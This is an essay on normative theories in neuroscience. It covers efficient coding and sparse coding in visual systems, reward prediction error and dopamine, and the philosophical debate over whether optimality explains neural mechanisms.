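The other kind of redundancy comes from correlations between cells. Roughly 100 million light-sensitive cells in the retina feed about a million ganglion cells, and neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness. If the signals of two neighbouring light-sensitive cells each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, then their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are uncorrelated and have variances of 1.9 and 0.1. If the retina amplifies the difference about 4.4 times as much as the sum, the two outputs have equal variance, and neither wastes capacity repeating the other. Theorists call this whitening.

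A ganglion cell can do something similar by responding to light at one point and subtracting the light around it. Physiologists had discovered this arrangement in the 1950s. A cell's receptive field is the area in which light affects its firing. In many ganglion cells, this field has an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, or the reverse. ON cells fire more when there is light in the centre, and OFF cells fire more when the centre is dark.

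The best solution depends on how much noise there is. Suppose each light-sensitive cell adds independent noise with a variance of 0.001. The difference signal, with its variance of 0.1, is 100 times as strong as the noise. In dim light, where few photons arrive, the noise might have a variance of 0.5. The sum is then almost four times as strong as the noise, but the difference is only a fifth as strong, and amplifying it would fill the output range with noise. Keeping the sum, which averages over neighbouring points, works better.

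Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich worked out the consequences for whole images. In natural scenes, power falls roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency (the number of light–dark cycles per degree of the visual field), so fine detail has much less power than coarse structure. Whitening a scene therefore means boosting fine detail, up to the frequency at which noise swamps the signal. In bright light, the resulting filter favours intermediate frequencies, which corresponds to a receptive field with a strong surround. In dim light, this happens at a lower frequency, so the filter passes only coarse structure, and the receptive field has a weaker surround and a wider centre.

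Real retinas behave this way. Atick shows sensitivity curves from cats and macaques that change from the first kind of filter to the second as the light dims in tenfold steps. But other researchers had published those curves in 1966 and 1974, so the theory explained known facts instead of predicting new ones.

Hans van Hateren made a similar calculation for flies in 1992. He derived the filters that would send the most information through a noisy channel with a limited range. In bright light, these filters respond to changes, and in dim light, they average their input. Zheng, Nikolaev and colleagues (2009) report in *Network Adaptation Improves Temporal Representation of Naturalistic Stimuli in Drosophila Eye* that the filters roughly matched the responses of blowfly cells to flashes on backgrounds of different brightness. In their own experiment, they repeatedly showed fruit flies a one-second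 natural pattern of light. The flies' large monopolar cells gradually spread their responses over a wider range, with a time constant of 1.4 seconds in bright light and 5.4 seconds in dim light. Theory favours a flat distribution of responses if the range of the voltage is fixed, and a bell curve if its variance is fixed. Adaptation improved the code, but the cells' responses reached neither of these distributions.

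### Natural movies and white noise

If neurons are adapted specifically to natural scenes, their code should be less efficient for other stimuli. Yang Dan, Joseph Atick and Clay Reid tested this in *Efficient Coding of Natural Scenes in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus* (1996) by recording from single cells in cats' lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the retina to the visual cortex. They showed the cats natural movies, in which most of the power lies in slow changes. The responses had an almost flat spectrum, with power varying by only about 10 per cent between 3 and 15 cycles per second.

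They also showed the cats white noise, a flickering pattern with equal power at every frequency. The spectrum of the responses was not flat, so the cells apply a filter that boosts fast changes rather than flattening whatever spectrum they receive. This filter offsets the excess of slow changes in natural movies, but it gives the responses to white noise an excess of fast ones. The experiment covered only correlations over time in single cells, and it left open whether different cells are also uncorrelated with one another.

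Whitening is not the best strategy for every objective, either. Park and Pillow show that if the objective penalizes large errors especially heavily and noise is low, the best code can preserve or even strengthen correlations. The flat spectrum therefore supports the combined assumptions that the cells are adapted to natural movies, that noise is low, and that information is roughly the right objective.

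### Sparse coding

Whitening alone does not determine the shape of the filters. If two outputs are uncorrelated and equally strong, their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are too, but they come from different filters. Predicting particular filters requires another constraint. For the visual cortex, Bruno Olshausen and David Field chose sparseness, which means that each image should activate only a few of the units.

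In *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties by Learning a Sparse Code for Natural Images* (1996), they described a small patch of an image, I(x), as a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ(x), with activities aᵢ as the weights. They looked for the patterns and activities that minimize

E = Σₓ [I(x) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the error in reconstructing the patch. The second penalizes activity through a function S, such as the absolute value, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Suppose that a single activity of 2 and four activities of 1 reconstruct an edge equally well. In both cases the squares sum to 4, but with the absolute value as S, the penalty is 2λ for the single activity and 4λ for the four, so the objective favors the sparser description.

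Olshausen and Field started with random patterns and trained them on patches from photographs of natural scenes. For each patch, the program found the activities that minimized E. It then adjusted the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error, and repeated this with new patches. The patterns became small stripes and edges, each at a particular place, angle and width. They resembled the receptive fields of simple cells, which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had discovered in the visual cortex decades earlier.

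The model learned edges even though nothing in its objective specified them. They arose from the structure of natural images and the demand for sparseness. But the comparison with real neurons was mostly about general shape, and modelers could choose the details of the sparseness penalty. In 2002, Dario Ringach reported that many simple cells in macaques have blob-like receptive fields, which the sparse coding model did not produce. Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer obtained a more realistic mixture in 2007 by penalizing the number of active units instead of the size of their activity. Their model fits the cells better, but it also shows how much the prediction depends on the choice of penalty, which no one had measured independently. Interpretability researchers have since adapted sparse coding to artificial networks as sparse autoencoders.

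### Patterns across the retina

Some recent studies have tested predictions about features that nobody had mapped. For an animal on the ground, the lower part of the visual field is usually darker than the sky, so signals from there are noisier. The argument about dim light then applies across space as well as time. Ganglion cells that receive light from the ground should have broader, weaker surrounds than those that receive light from the sky.

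Divyansh Gupta, Wiktor Młynarski and colleagues tested this in mice by recording from thousands of ganglion cells across a large part of the retina (*Panoramic visual statistics shape retina-wide organization of receptive fields*, 2023). Młynarski recounts that the surrounds varied smoothly from the lower to the upper visual field as the theory predicted, with a rapid change at the horizon. This is stronger evidence than the older data on dim light because the theory came before the measurements. A rival explanation would have to account for both the general trend and the change at the horizon.

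Efficient coding also predicted how cells should be positioned. The receptive fields of each type of ganglion cell cover the visual field like tiles, forming a mosaic. In *Inter-mosaic coordination of retinal receptive fields*, Suva Roy, Na Young Jun and colleagues (2021) calculated how the mosaics of ON and OFF cells should line up to transmit the most information about natural images. In the best arrangement, the mosaics were anti-aligned, meaning that the centres of ON and OFF receptive fields were farther apart than they would be by chance. They then found this arrangement in recordings from rats and primates, in pairs of ON and OFF types that respond to similar features. Pairs that respond to different features had unrelated mosaics, so the anti-alignment was not simply a general tendency of ganglion cells to avoid one another.

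In a second study from 2021, Jun, Greg Field and John Pearson found that the optimal arrangement switches from aligned to anti-aligned mosaics as the noise or image statistics change. The observed arrangement therefore supports the theory only if real retinas have a noise level at which anti-alignment is optimal. Researchers would have to measure that noise separately.

### Why are there so many types of ganglion cell?

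Efficient coding can also explain why the retina has both ON and OFF cells. Dividing the work between them allows the retina to send the same information with fewer spikes. OFF cells usually outnumber ON cells, perhaps because natural scenes contain more dark contrasts than bright ones. But according to *The Standard Model of the Retina* (Meister, 2025), the theory calls for only two types, one ON and one OFF, while the retina has about 40. Virgili and Marre cite lower counts, at least 32 types in mice and between 23 and 32 in macaques, but these are still far more than two.

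Part of the problem may be that theorists have used overly simple models of the neuron. Most assume that a ganglion cell is quasi-linear, meaning it adds up the light in its receptive field with fixed weights and then applies a threshold or a similar curve. But Y cells in the cat fire whenever an experimenter rearranges the light in their receptive field, even if the total stays the same. Meister attributes this to the bipolar cells that supply them. The connections from bipolar cells to the ganglion cell pass on increases in signal and block decreases. If the signal in one bipolar cell goes up by 1 and the signal in another goes down by 1, the ganglion cell receives 1 instead of zero.

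Two types of ganglion cell that look almost identical in a quasi-linear model may respond differently to a natural scene. A richer model could capture the difference, but it would have more parameters. Virgili and Marre warn that the objective may then have several optimal solutions, and that the real retina may not be one of them.

Meister's standard model is one of these richer models, and it is mechanistic. Light drives many bipolar cells in parallel. Their connections to each ganglion cell pass on increases in their output but not decreases, and the ganglion cell adds up the results, sometimes with inhibition from amacrine cells. With different weights and connections, the same basic circuit explains cells that respond to texture, to motion in one direction, or to an approaching surface. Meister thinks physiologists now understand the retina better than almost any other part of the central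 nervous system, but he says there is still no theory of why it has the cell types it does.

The statistics of natural stimuli are uncertain too. Theorists usually take them from photographs, but what reaches the retina also depends on the animal's eyes, posture and movements. Virgili and Marre give the example of ganglion cells that respond to motion in one direction. In mice and rabbits, these cells prefer the same speed across the visual field but different speeds across the retina, because the animals' eyes differ in size. How often a stimulus occurs is also an imperfect guide to its importance. A mouse may seldom see a bird of prey diving at it, but failing to detect one could be fatal.

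### Selective computation

Meister suggests that the retina may serve more to discard information than to preserve it, a view he calls selective computation. He estimates that the cones, the cells used for daylight vision, can carry about a billion bits a second, while human perception extracts only about 10. Removing redundancy cannot explain so large a reduction. Even if 99 per cent of the cones' signal were redundant, removing that part would leave 10 million bits a second. These figures do not show that the retina does most of the discarding, because much of it could happen later in the brain. Meister says only that the retina probably begins the process.

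Selective computation is close to Barlow's password hypothesis. If each cell type extracted a feature that the animal needs for a particular purpose, that would explain why there are so many types. Some cases fit this view. For example, one type of ganglion cell in mice responds to slow movement of the whole image and signals to brain areas that help keep the eyes steady. But cells often match behaviour less closely. Mice run from a dark shape that expands overhead, and some ganglion cells respond to such shapes, but the same cells also respond to flashed objects, which mice do not flee. Virgili and Marre add that at least two cell types seem to contribute to the escape response, and that one of them is also sensitive to whether an image recurs after an eye movement.

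Młynarski tries to explain the diversity without giving up the general form of a normative theory. Cells may have different objectives. When contrast changes, some ganglion cells gradually become less responsive and others more so. Model neurons reproduce both patterns if some are optimized more for encoding each stimulus accurately and others more for quickly detecting that conditions have changed. Cells with the same objective can also differ because they receive different inputs, such as light from the ground or from the sky. Optimizing a whole population together can also produce different cells, because each encodes what the others miss, as in the ON and OFF mosaics. So far, these explanations account for particular differences between cells, but not for the full set of types.

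Virgili and Marre see efficient coding as a useful approximation for cells that contribute to many behaviours, because sending as much information as possible may come close to the best compromise among them. This could be why the theory works fairly well for the midget and parasol cells of primates, two common types that serve many visual behaviours. For a cell that serves only a few behaviours, Virgili and Marre would replace information with an objective taken from the task, such as locating a cricket that a mouse is hunting. Anything in the scene that is irrelevant to the task then counts as noise, even in daylight. In a 2021 study of flies, Sinha and colleagues treated all variation not caused by motion of the whole scene as noise, and the best motion detector took a very different form.

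A theorist who can assign a separate objective to each cell type could explain almost any retina after the fact, so the objectives need independent support. Experimenters can now inactivate particular types of ganglion cell in mice and see which behaviours suffer. If inactivating a type that supposedly serves hunting doesn't affect hunting, either the proposed objective is wrong or other cells can do the same job.

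## What kind of theory is reward prediction error?

The theory of reward prediction error starts from an objective for the whole animal, to get as much reward as possible, whereas efficient coding starts from an objective for a sensory neuron. It ends with the claim that dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine across large parts of the brain, signal through their firing the difference between the reward an animal receives or newly expects and the reward it had predicted.

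### Learning to predict reward

In a reinforcement learning problem, an agent, such as an animal or a computer program, moves through a series of states. In each state it chooses an action, which affects both its reward and the state it enters next. Its objective is to maximize the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after that, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes three steps later counts as 0.73.

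Actions are hard to evaluate when their consequences come much later. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) gives the example of a rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze but reaches the dead end only many steps later. It helps if the rat can estimate the value V of each position, which is the discounted reward it can expect from there on. The rat could check its estimates at the end of each run, but it would have to remember every position it had passed through.

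Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, makes the wait unnecessary. If the estimates are right, the value of a state equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, on average. The agent can therefore calculate an error at every step:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

It then adds αδ to its estimate for the state it has just left, where α is the learning rate.

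Suppose a light comes on and juice worth 1 arrives two seconds later. Let V₁ be the value of the first second after the light and V₂ the value of the second, both starting at zero. Set the discount factor γ to 1 and the learning rate α to 0.5. The light comes at unpredictable times, so the value of the state before it stays at about zero. The error is V₁ when the light comes on, V₂ − V₁ a second later, and 1 − V₂ when the juice arrives.

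| Trial | Error at the light | Error one second later | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Juice omitted after training | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial, the juice is unexpected, so the agent raises V₂ to 0.5. On the second trial, the later state already has a positive value, so the agent raises V₁ to 0.25 when it reaches that state. Over further trials, the error moves back until it occurs only at the light, which nothing predicts.

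### The match with dopamine neurons

Schultz had recorded from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. Early in training, most of the cells fired a short burst just after a drop of juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its usual rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light. Schultz and colleagues recognized the temporal-difference error in this pattern. The gradual backward movement in the middle rows of the table was harder to find, but Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported it in mice in 2022.

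The match depends on an assumption about time. To predict when juice will come, the model needs a separate adjustable weight for each moment after the light, and Schultz and colleagues admitted that virtually nothing was known about how the brain represents such intervals. They also found that when juice came half a second early, the neurons fired but did not dip at the usual time. The model in the worked example would predict a dip, because juice that came a second early would leave V₂ at 1 and make the error at the usual time −1. A modeller can remove this dip by assuming that the animal treats the early juice as the end of the trial. *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations* (Cone, Clopath and Shouval, 2024) instead proposes a model that learns its representation of time rather than starting with a fixed one for every stimulus.

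### Three claims in one theory

Marr's levels separate claims that the theory combines. Maximizing reward is the computational problem. Temporal-difference learning is one algorithm for the prediction part of that problem, and dopamine firing is the proposed physical implementation of the prediction error, δ. An animal could learn by temporal differences without dopamine, or dopamine could signal prediction errors that the brain calculates with another algorithm.

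Starkweather and Uchida (2020), in *Dopamine reward prediction errors*, describe reinforcement learning theories as a normative perspective. *Nonhuman gamblers* calls the algorithms normative too, on the grounds that they prescribe how an agent should behave to maximize its payoff. But temporal-difference learning does not follow from the objective of maximizing payoff the way a fly neuron's best response curve follows from the distribution of contrasts. Mathematicians have proved that temporal-difference estimates converge on the true values under certain conditions, but other algorithms also converge, including the one that waits until the end of each run to update its estimates. To derive temporal-difference learning as the best solution, a theorist would have to specify the limits on the brain's memory and computation and show that no other algorithm does better within them.

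Almost none of the evidence tests the objective. Experimenters give juice to a thirsty monkey and call the juice a reward because the monkey will work for it. They can then use recordings and interventions to test whether dopamine behaves like a prediction error and whether animals learn from it.

### Does learning depend on the error?

Dopamine neurons might come to respond to a light simply because juice has often followed it. Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001), in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, used a procedure called blocking to test this possibility against learning from prediction errors. They first taught monkeys that picture A preceded juice and picture B did not. They then showed picture X with A and picture Y with B, and gave juice after both pairs. X and Y preceded juice equally often, but only the juice after B and Y was a surprise.

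When the pictures X and Y later appeared alone, the monkeys typically licked in anticipation for about a third of a second after Y and not at all after X. Of 85 dopamine neurons, 39 responded only to Y, none responded only to X, and 16 responded to both. Waelti and colleagues attribute the responses to X mainly to generalization between similar pictures, because 13 of those 16 cells had also responded to B before juice followed it. When juice was withheld, 30 cells fired less after Y, but only one did after X. Pairing a picture with juice was therefore not enough to produce the usual dopamine response.

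These recordings can't show that dopamine causes the learning. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used optogenetics, in which light switches on neurons that carry an added light-sensitive protein. They repeated the blocking procedure in rats and activated dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about the redundant cue, which they would otherwise have ignored. *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* also describes the reverse experiment, which silenced the dopamine burst at a familiar cue. If that burst were the prediction of reward, silencing it should have made the reward surprising and allowed learning about the added cue. Blocking persisted, which suggests that the burst at the cue is also a prediction error.

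Most experiments of this kind measure behaviour. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) points out that they did not test whether dopamine produces the representations of value in the neurons that receive it.

### How closely do the numbers agree?

Bayer and Glimcher (2005), in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*, tested whether the neurons' firing fits the arithmetic of a prediction error. Monkeys had to find the best moment to move their eyes to a target. Within a rewarded window, later movements earned more water, and the window shifted without warning about every hundred trials. For each neuron, the researchers then looked for the weighted sum of the current reward and the ten before it that best predicted its firing.

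If an animal updates its prediction by half of each error, the error on a trial is the current reward minus 0.5 times the previous reward, minus 0.25 times the one before that, and so on, with the weight halving for each earlier reward. The fitted weights had this general form, with a large positive weight for the current reward and negative weights that shrank towards zero over the previous six or seven rewards. The fitting procedure did not require this pattern. Reward history significantly affected 44 of the 50 neurons and accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in firing on average.

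The agreement held only for outcomes that were better than expected or slightly worse. When an outcome was clearly worse than expected, the neurons stopped firing, regardless of how much worse it was. Their normal rate is about five spikes per second, which leaves little room for a decrease. Andrew Hart and colleagues (2014) later measured dopamine itself in rats and found that its concentration tracked negative errors as well as positive ones. The limit in Bayer and Glimcher's measurements may therefore not apply to the chemical signal that other neurons receive.

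Bayer and Glimcher also found no systematic relation between the error signal and how the monkeys changed their timing on the next trial. The highly trained monkeys seem to have used other information to decide when to move. A brain area can apparently keep computing an error even when current behaviour hardly depends on it.

### A test for every version of the theory

A poor fit may mean only that the modeller chose the wrong learning rate or measure of reward. A good fit for one learning model also does little to rule out others, because different models can produce highly correlated estimates of the error, as *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* warns.

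The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean approached the problem by asking what all prediction-error signals must have in common. Caplin (2010), in *Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error*, sets out the resulting axioms. Let δ(z, p) be the activity when a person receives prize z from lottery p. The axioms require the following:

1. If prize z produces more activity than prize z′ when both come from one lottery, it does so for every lottery that can yield both.
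2. If a prize produces more activity when it comes from lottery p than from lottery q, the same is true of every other prize that both lotteries can yield.
3. All fully expected prizes produce the same activity.

With only two possible prizes, a signal can be written as a prediction error for some measure of reward and some measure of expectation if and only if it meets all these conditions. The experimenter does not need to know how the subject learns, what the prizes are worth to that person, or how steeply activity rises with the error.

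The axioms exclude some plausible alternatives. Suppose a person can win or lose $5, and a brain area responds to the size of a surprise, whether good or bad. If the chance of winning is 25 per cent, the average outcome is a loss of $2.50, so winning is a surprise of $7.50 and losing is a surprise of $2.50. If the chance is 75 per cent, the two surprises swap sizes. Winning therefore produces more activity than losing in the first lottery and less in the second, which violates the first axiom. An area that responds only to the prize itself would violate the third, since a certain win would produce more activity than a certain loss.

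Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010) applied the test to brain scans in *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model*. Activity in the striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons, satisfied the axioms, as did activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex. Activity in the anterior insula did not, and may reflect how striking an outcome is. This result ruled out every prediction-error model of that area, whatever its parameters. Brain scans measure changes in blood oxygen, which signals other than dopamine also affect. However, Hart and colleagues found that dopamine release in rats also satisfied the axioms.

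Passing the test does not identify the learning algorithm, because the axioms specify how activity depends on prizes and expectations but not how the expectations arose.

### One prediction or many?

In the standard algorithm, all dopamine neurons signal the same error, measured against the same prediction of average reward. Will Dabney and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, tested a version in which different neurons measure error against different predictions. The idea came from distributional reinforcement learning, which computer scientists had developed to predict the whole range of possible rewards as well as their average.

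Each predictor in their model has one learning rate for positive errors, α⁺, and another for negative errors, α⁻. Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. A predictor settles at the value V where the upward and downward adjustments balance:

½α⁺(10 − V) = ½α⁻V, and so V = 10α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻)

With equal learning rates, V is 5. An optimistic predictor that learns three times as fast from positive errors settles at 7.5, and a pessimistic one with the opposite ratio settles at 2.5. If the reward is always 5, all three settle at 5. Together, the predictors distinguish a gamble from a certain reward with the same average, which a single predictor cannot do.

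Each dopamine neuron should therefore have a reward size at which its response changes from a dip to a burst, and this reversal point should vary between neurons. The model also predicts that neurons with high reversal points will respond more steeply to rewards above that point than to rewards below it, because their optimism comes from weighting positive errors more heavily than negative ones. Dabney and colleagues found both patterns in recordings from mice given seven sizes of reward, and they reconstructed the approximate distribution of rewards from the neurons' responses.

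In 2025, Adam Lowet and colleagues found that the mouse striatum contains information about the spread of rewards, separate from their average. When they destroyed the striatum's dopamine inputs, this information became disorganized, but the representation of the average survived.

The objective of maximizing average reward doesn't explain why a brain would track the spread of rewards. Heiko Schütt, Dongjae Kim and Wei Ji Ma (2024) proposed a different objective in *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward*. They calculated which population of neurons would transmit the most information about rewards, given the distribution of those rewards, and found that it shared several features with recorded dopamine neurons, including the spread of reversal points. This is a normative theory of the same form as efficient coding in the retina. It explains the variety among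 the cells by what they transmit, whereas Dabney and colleagues explain it by how the cells learn, and both explanations may be right.

### Errors about things other than reward

The errors also seem to reflect value that an animal infers. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016) recorded dopamine neurons in rats given cues that had never been paired with reward, but from which the rats could infer that reward was likely. A rat might learn that a tone precedes a click, and only later that the click precedes food. Simple temporal-difference learning would leave the tone with a value of zero, because the click had no value when the two were paired. The dopamine neurons nonetheless responded to the inferred value.

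*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine release also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues, before any reward was involved. In the tail of the mouse striatum, the errors seem to concern actions. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025) reports that dopamine there signals how unexpected a movement is. Manipulating the signal showed that it strengthens the habit of making the same movement after the same sound, whatever the reward. The signal could not support learning from reward on its own, but it helped stabilize associations that reward prediction errors had started.

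Even signals about reward may reflect only part of what an animal knows. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025) reports that dopamine in another part of the striatum matched an error calculated from the current stimulus alone more closely than one calculated from everything that predicted reward. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes a related proposal by Nathaniel Daw, Ilana Witten and colleagues that each dopamine neuron receives a limited set of inputs and only the population as a whole carries the full error.

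These findings leave the idea of learning from errors intact, but they weaken the claim that dopamine is one uniform signal about reward. They also give modellers more freedom, since an unexpected response in some region could be a prediction error about something nobody has yet identified.

### Does dopamine make the brain look back?

In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that dopamine has a different role. In their model, called ANCCR, dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to look back for its cause. When a reward arrives, the animal updates its estimate of how often the cue precedes the reward, P(cue | reward). It obtains the forward prediction by Bayes' rule:

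P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose a tone precedes every reward, but only one tone in ten leads to a reward. The backward probability is 1 and the ratio P(reward)/P(cue) is 0.1, so the forward probability is 0.1. If rewards stop, the ratio falls to zero and the animal stops responding to the tone, but the backward probability stays at 1 because the animal updates it only when a reward arrives.

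The two accounts predict many of the same familiar results, including the shift of the dopamine response from reward to cue, but they make different predictions for the following experiments.

| Experiment | Prediction-error models | Retrospective model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same uncued reward | Dopamine response shrinks | Dopamine response grows |
| Put ten times as much time between cue–reward pairs | Learning takes more total time | Learning takes the same total time |
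| Stop rewarding a cue until the animal ignores it, then give rewards without it | Old memory survives, so relearning is fast | Old memory fades, so relearning is slow |
| Add extra rewards between the usual pairs | Uncued extras weaken the original cue more than extras with their own cue | Both kinds weaken it equally |

Jeong and colleagues reported in 2022 that the dopamine response to repeated sugar rewards grew. According to The Transmitter, the group's model, ANCCR, also predicted dopamine release better than the classic prediction-error model in all 11 experiments.

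Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught mice that a tone preceded sugar water. With a minute between trials, the mice needed 94 trials on average to learn. With ten minutes, they needed about 9, so the total time was nearly the same. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials with the one-minute gap and 3.6 with the ten-minute gap. Mice that had only six trials a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly per trial as those that had 50, so having fewer trials a day did not explain the faster learning with longer gaps. With an hour between trials, the mice needed 3.6 trials to learn, more than the 1.3 expected if learning per trial sped up in strict proportion to the gap.

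ANCCR yields this proportionality because the animal has to estimate its backward probabilities and the overall rates of cues and rewards over the same past period. If rewards are ten times rarer, each one must change the estimate ten times as much. Burke and colleagues compared the models using a score that penalizes poor fit and extra parameters, where lower is better. ANCCR scored 347 and a standard temporal-difference model scored 446, but making the temporal-difference model's learning rate proportional to the time between rewards lowered its score to 353. Most of the misfit therefore came from assuming a fixed learning rate, which a prediction-error theorist could give up. The modified model still needed somewhat more total time to learn at longer intervals and did not reproduce the final size of the dopamine responses. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025)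 found another effect of spacing: dopamine rose steadily as mice ran towards a reward when the gaps between trials were short, but not when they were long.

The third experiment concerns a weakness of simple prediction-error models. They imply that a cue's value has fallen to zero once an animal stops responding to it, yet the animal usually relearns the association quickly. Modellers explain this by supposing that the animal infers a new hidden context when rewards stop, and stores the old value with the old context. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation in mice. The mice heard a tone without reward until they ignored it, and on later days received rewards after a different tone. If the first tone's memory was stored with the old context, these later rewards should not have affected it. But the mice relearned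 the first tone slowly, although they relearned the second one quickly after it too had gone unrewarded. This result favours ANCCR, as does a related experiment with the two tones interleaved, in which suppressing dopamine neurons at the moment of reward protected the first tone's memory.

In the fourth experiment, by contrast, Lechen Qian and colleagues found that uncued extra rewards weakened the response to the original cue more than extra rewards with their own cue did. Jeong and colleagues reply that mice may treat the two cues as partly equivalent, so that a reward after either one helps to maintain the association. They point to signs of such generalization in both sets of data, but the original model did not include it. Prediction-error theorists also make auxiliary assumptions. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) argues that licking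 in such experiments follows the dopamine response rather than the value the animal has learned, which changes what a temporal-difference model predicts about behaviour.

Joe Paton, who has reanalysed experiments like those Jeong and colleagues ran in 2022, told The Transmitter that the group may have falsified one instance of the prediction-error model but not the whole class. Namboodiri agreed but replied that no single instance accounts for all the results, and that animals cannot be using a different algorithm in each paper's experiments. His laboratory developed ANCCR and ran three of the four experiments in the table, so independent replications would help considerably. A stricter comparison would fix each model's parameters, representation of time and rule for behaviour in one experiment, then use them unchanged in the others, as Hodgkin and Huxley did with their constants.

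## When does being near an optimum explain why a system is as it is?

The contrast cells in a fly's eye are close to the best design for sending information about natural scenes, but philosophers disagree about whether showing this explains the cells. David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts and activities of the mechanism behind it, and its equations correspond to causal relations among those parts. Wajnerman Paz (2017), in *Pluralistic Mechanism*, quotes a milder version by Kaplan, that a model explains to the extent that it meets this requirement. Craver objected to Hodgkin and Huxley's gating equations on the same grounds.

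Laughlin derived his prediction from measurements of natural scenes, without reference to any part of the fly, so by this standard it explains little until someone finds the mechanism. Mazviita Chirimuuta replied in 2014 that such calculations address a different question, which is why neurons should behave as they do, given the information they have to send. The calculations can explain this without any biophysical detail. Her main example was contrast normalization.

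### One computation, many circuits

Simple cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles. Their firing levels off at high contrast, yet the ratio between two cells' responses stays roughly constant, so other neurons can still tell the angle. In 1992 David Heeger proposed that each cell's drive is divided by the activity of its neighbours:

response of cell i = Eᵢ / (σ² + Σⱼ Eⱼ)

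Eᵢ is the drive from the cell's own inputs, the sum covers the local pool of cells, and σ² sets the contrast at which responses level off. In a pool of two cells with drives of 3 and 1, and with σ² equal to 4, the responses are 3/8 and 1/8. If a stronger contrast makes both drives ten times as large, the responses become 30/44 and 10/44. The first response has less than doubled, but it is still three times the second. If each cell were limited only by its own drive, the same increase would reduce the ratio of the two responses from 2.1 to 1.2.

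Matteo Carandini and Heeger argued in 2012 that the same division occurs in the retina, the auditory cortex, the smell system of insects and elsewhere. The biophysical mechanism differs from place to place. One is shunting inhibition, in which open channels let current leak through the membrane, so a given input changes the voltage less. Another is synaptic depression, in which the connections that carry the input weaken with use.

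Kaplan and Craver's requirement works well for a single brain area. The normalization equation explains a cell's responses to the extent that its terms correspond to real excitation and inhibition, and finding the channels or synapses responsible would improve the explanation. But this doesn't explain why such different circuits all perform division. Chirimuuta answers that they face a common demand, because many neurons can send more information if the activity around them scales down their own. She adds that the theory also covers what would happen under other conditions, since the best computation would change if the stimuli did. She cites a 2001 study by Wainwright and colleagues in which the settings of normalization shifted with recent visual input.

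Wajnerman Paz objects that the demands are as varied as the circuits. Carandini and Heeger list at least six uses for normalization. In the retina it keeps cells sensitive to small changes across a huge range of light levels, in a fly it helps identify a smell at any concentration, and in areas that control attention it can pick out the strongest response. So a common demand explains why normalization is widespread no better than a common circuit does. For a single area, Wajnerman Paz accepts both kinds of explanation, but he thinks explaining how the area works has to come before explaining why it works that way. A theorist who has shown that division is the best strategy must still show that this area divides, which requires at least an outline of the mechanism.

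Barberis (2017), in *Mechanism, Explanatory Pluralism and Efficient Coding Explanation in Neuroscience*, gives the optimality account more independence. He argues that a trade-off, such as the one between the speed and accuracy of an eye movement, is neither an event nor a part, and so cannot cause anything. He compares it to the bridges of Königsberg, where nobody could cross all seven exactly once because of the number of bridges at each bank and island, whoever the walker was. On this view, an efficient coding model contributes to an explanation without narrowing down the possible mechanisms.

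Barberis is right that the arithmetic of normalization holds whatever mechanism does the dividing. But it was mathematically impossible to cross each of the Königsberg bridges exactly once in a single walk, while an animal whose cortex didn't normalize would only be worse off. So the claim that the cortex normalizes because this sends more information is a causal claim about the cortex's history, and it needs separate evidence.

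### How a good fit can mislead

The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked careless claims of this kind in 1979. Their example was St Mark's Basilica in Venice, where mosaics fill the tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, between the arches under the dome. Resting a dome on rounded arches always creates such spaces, and the artists used them, but the mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spandrels for them. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists treated every trait as an adaptation and, when one story about its purpose failed, made up another. Critics call such explanations just-so stories, after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features.

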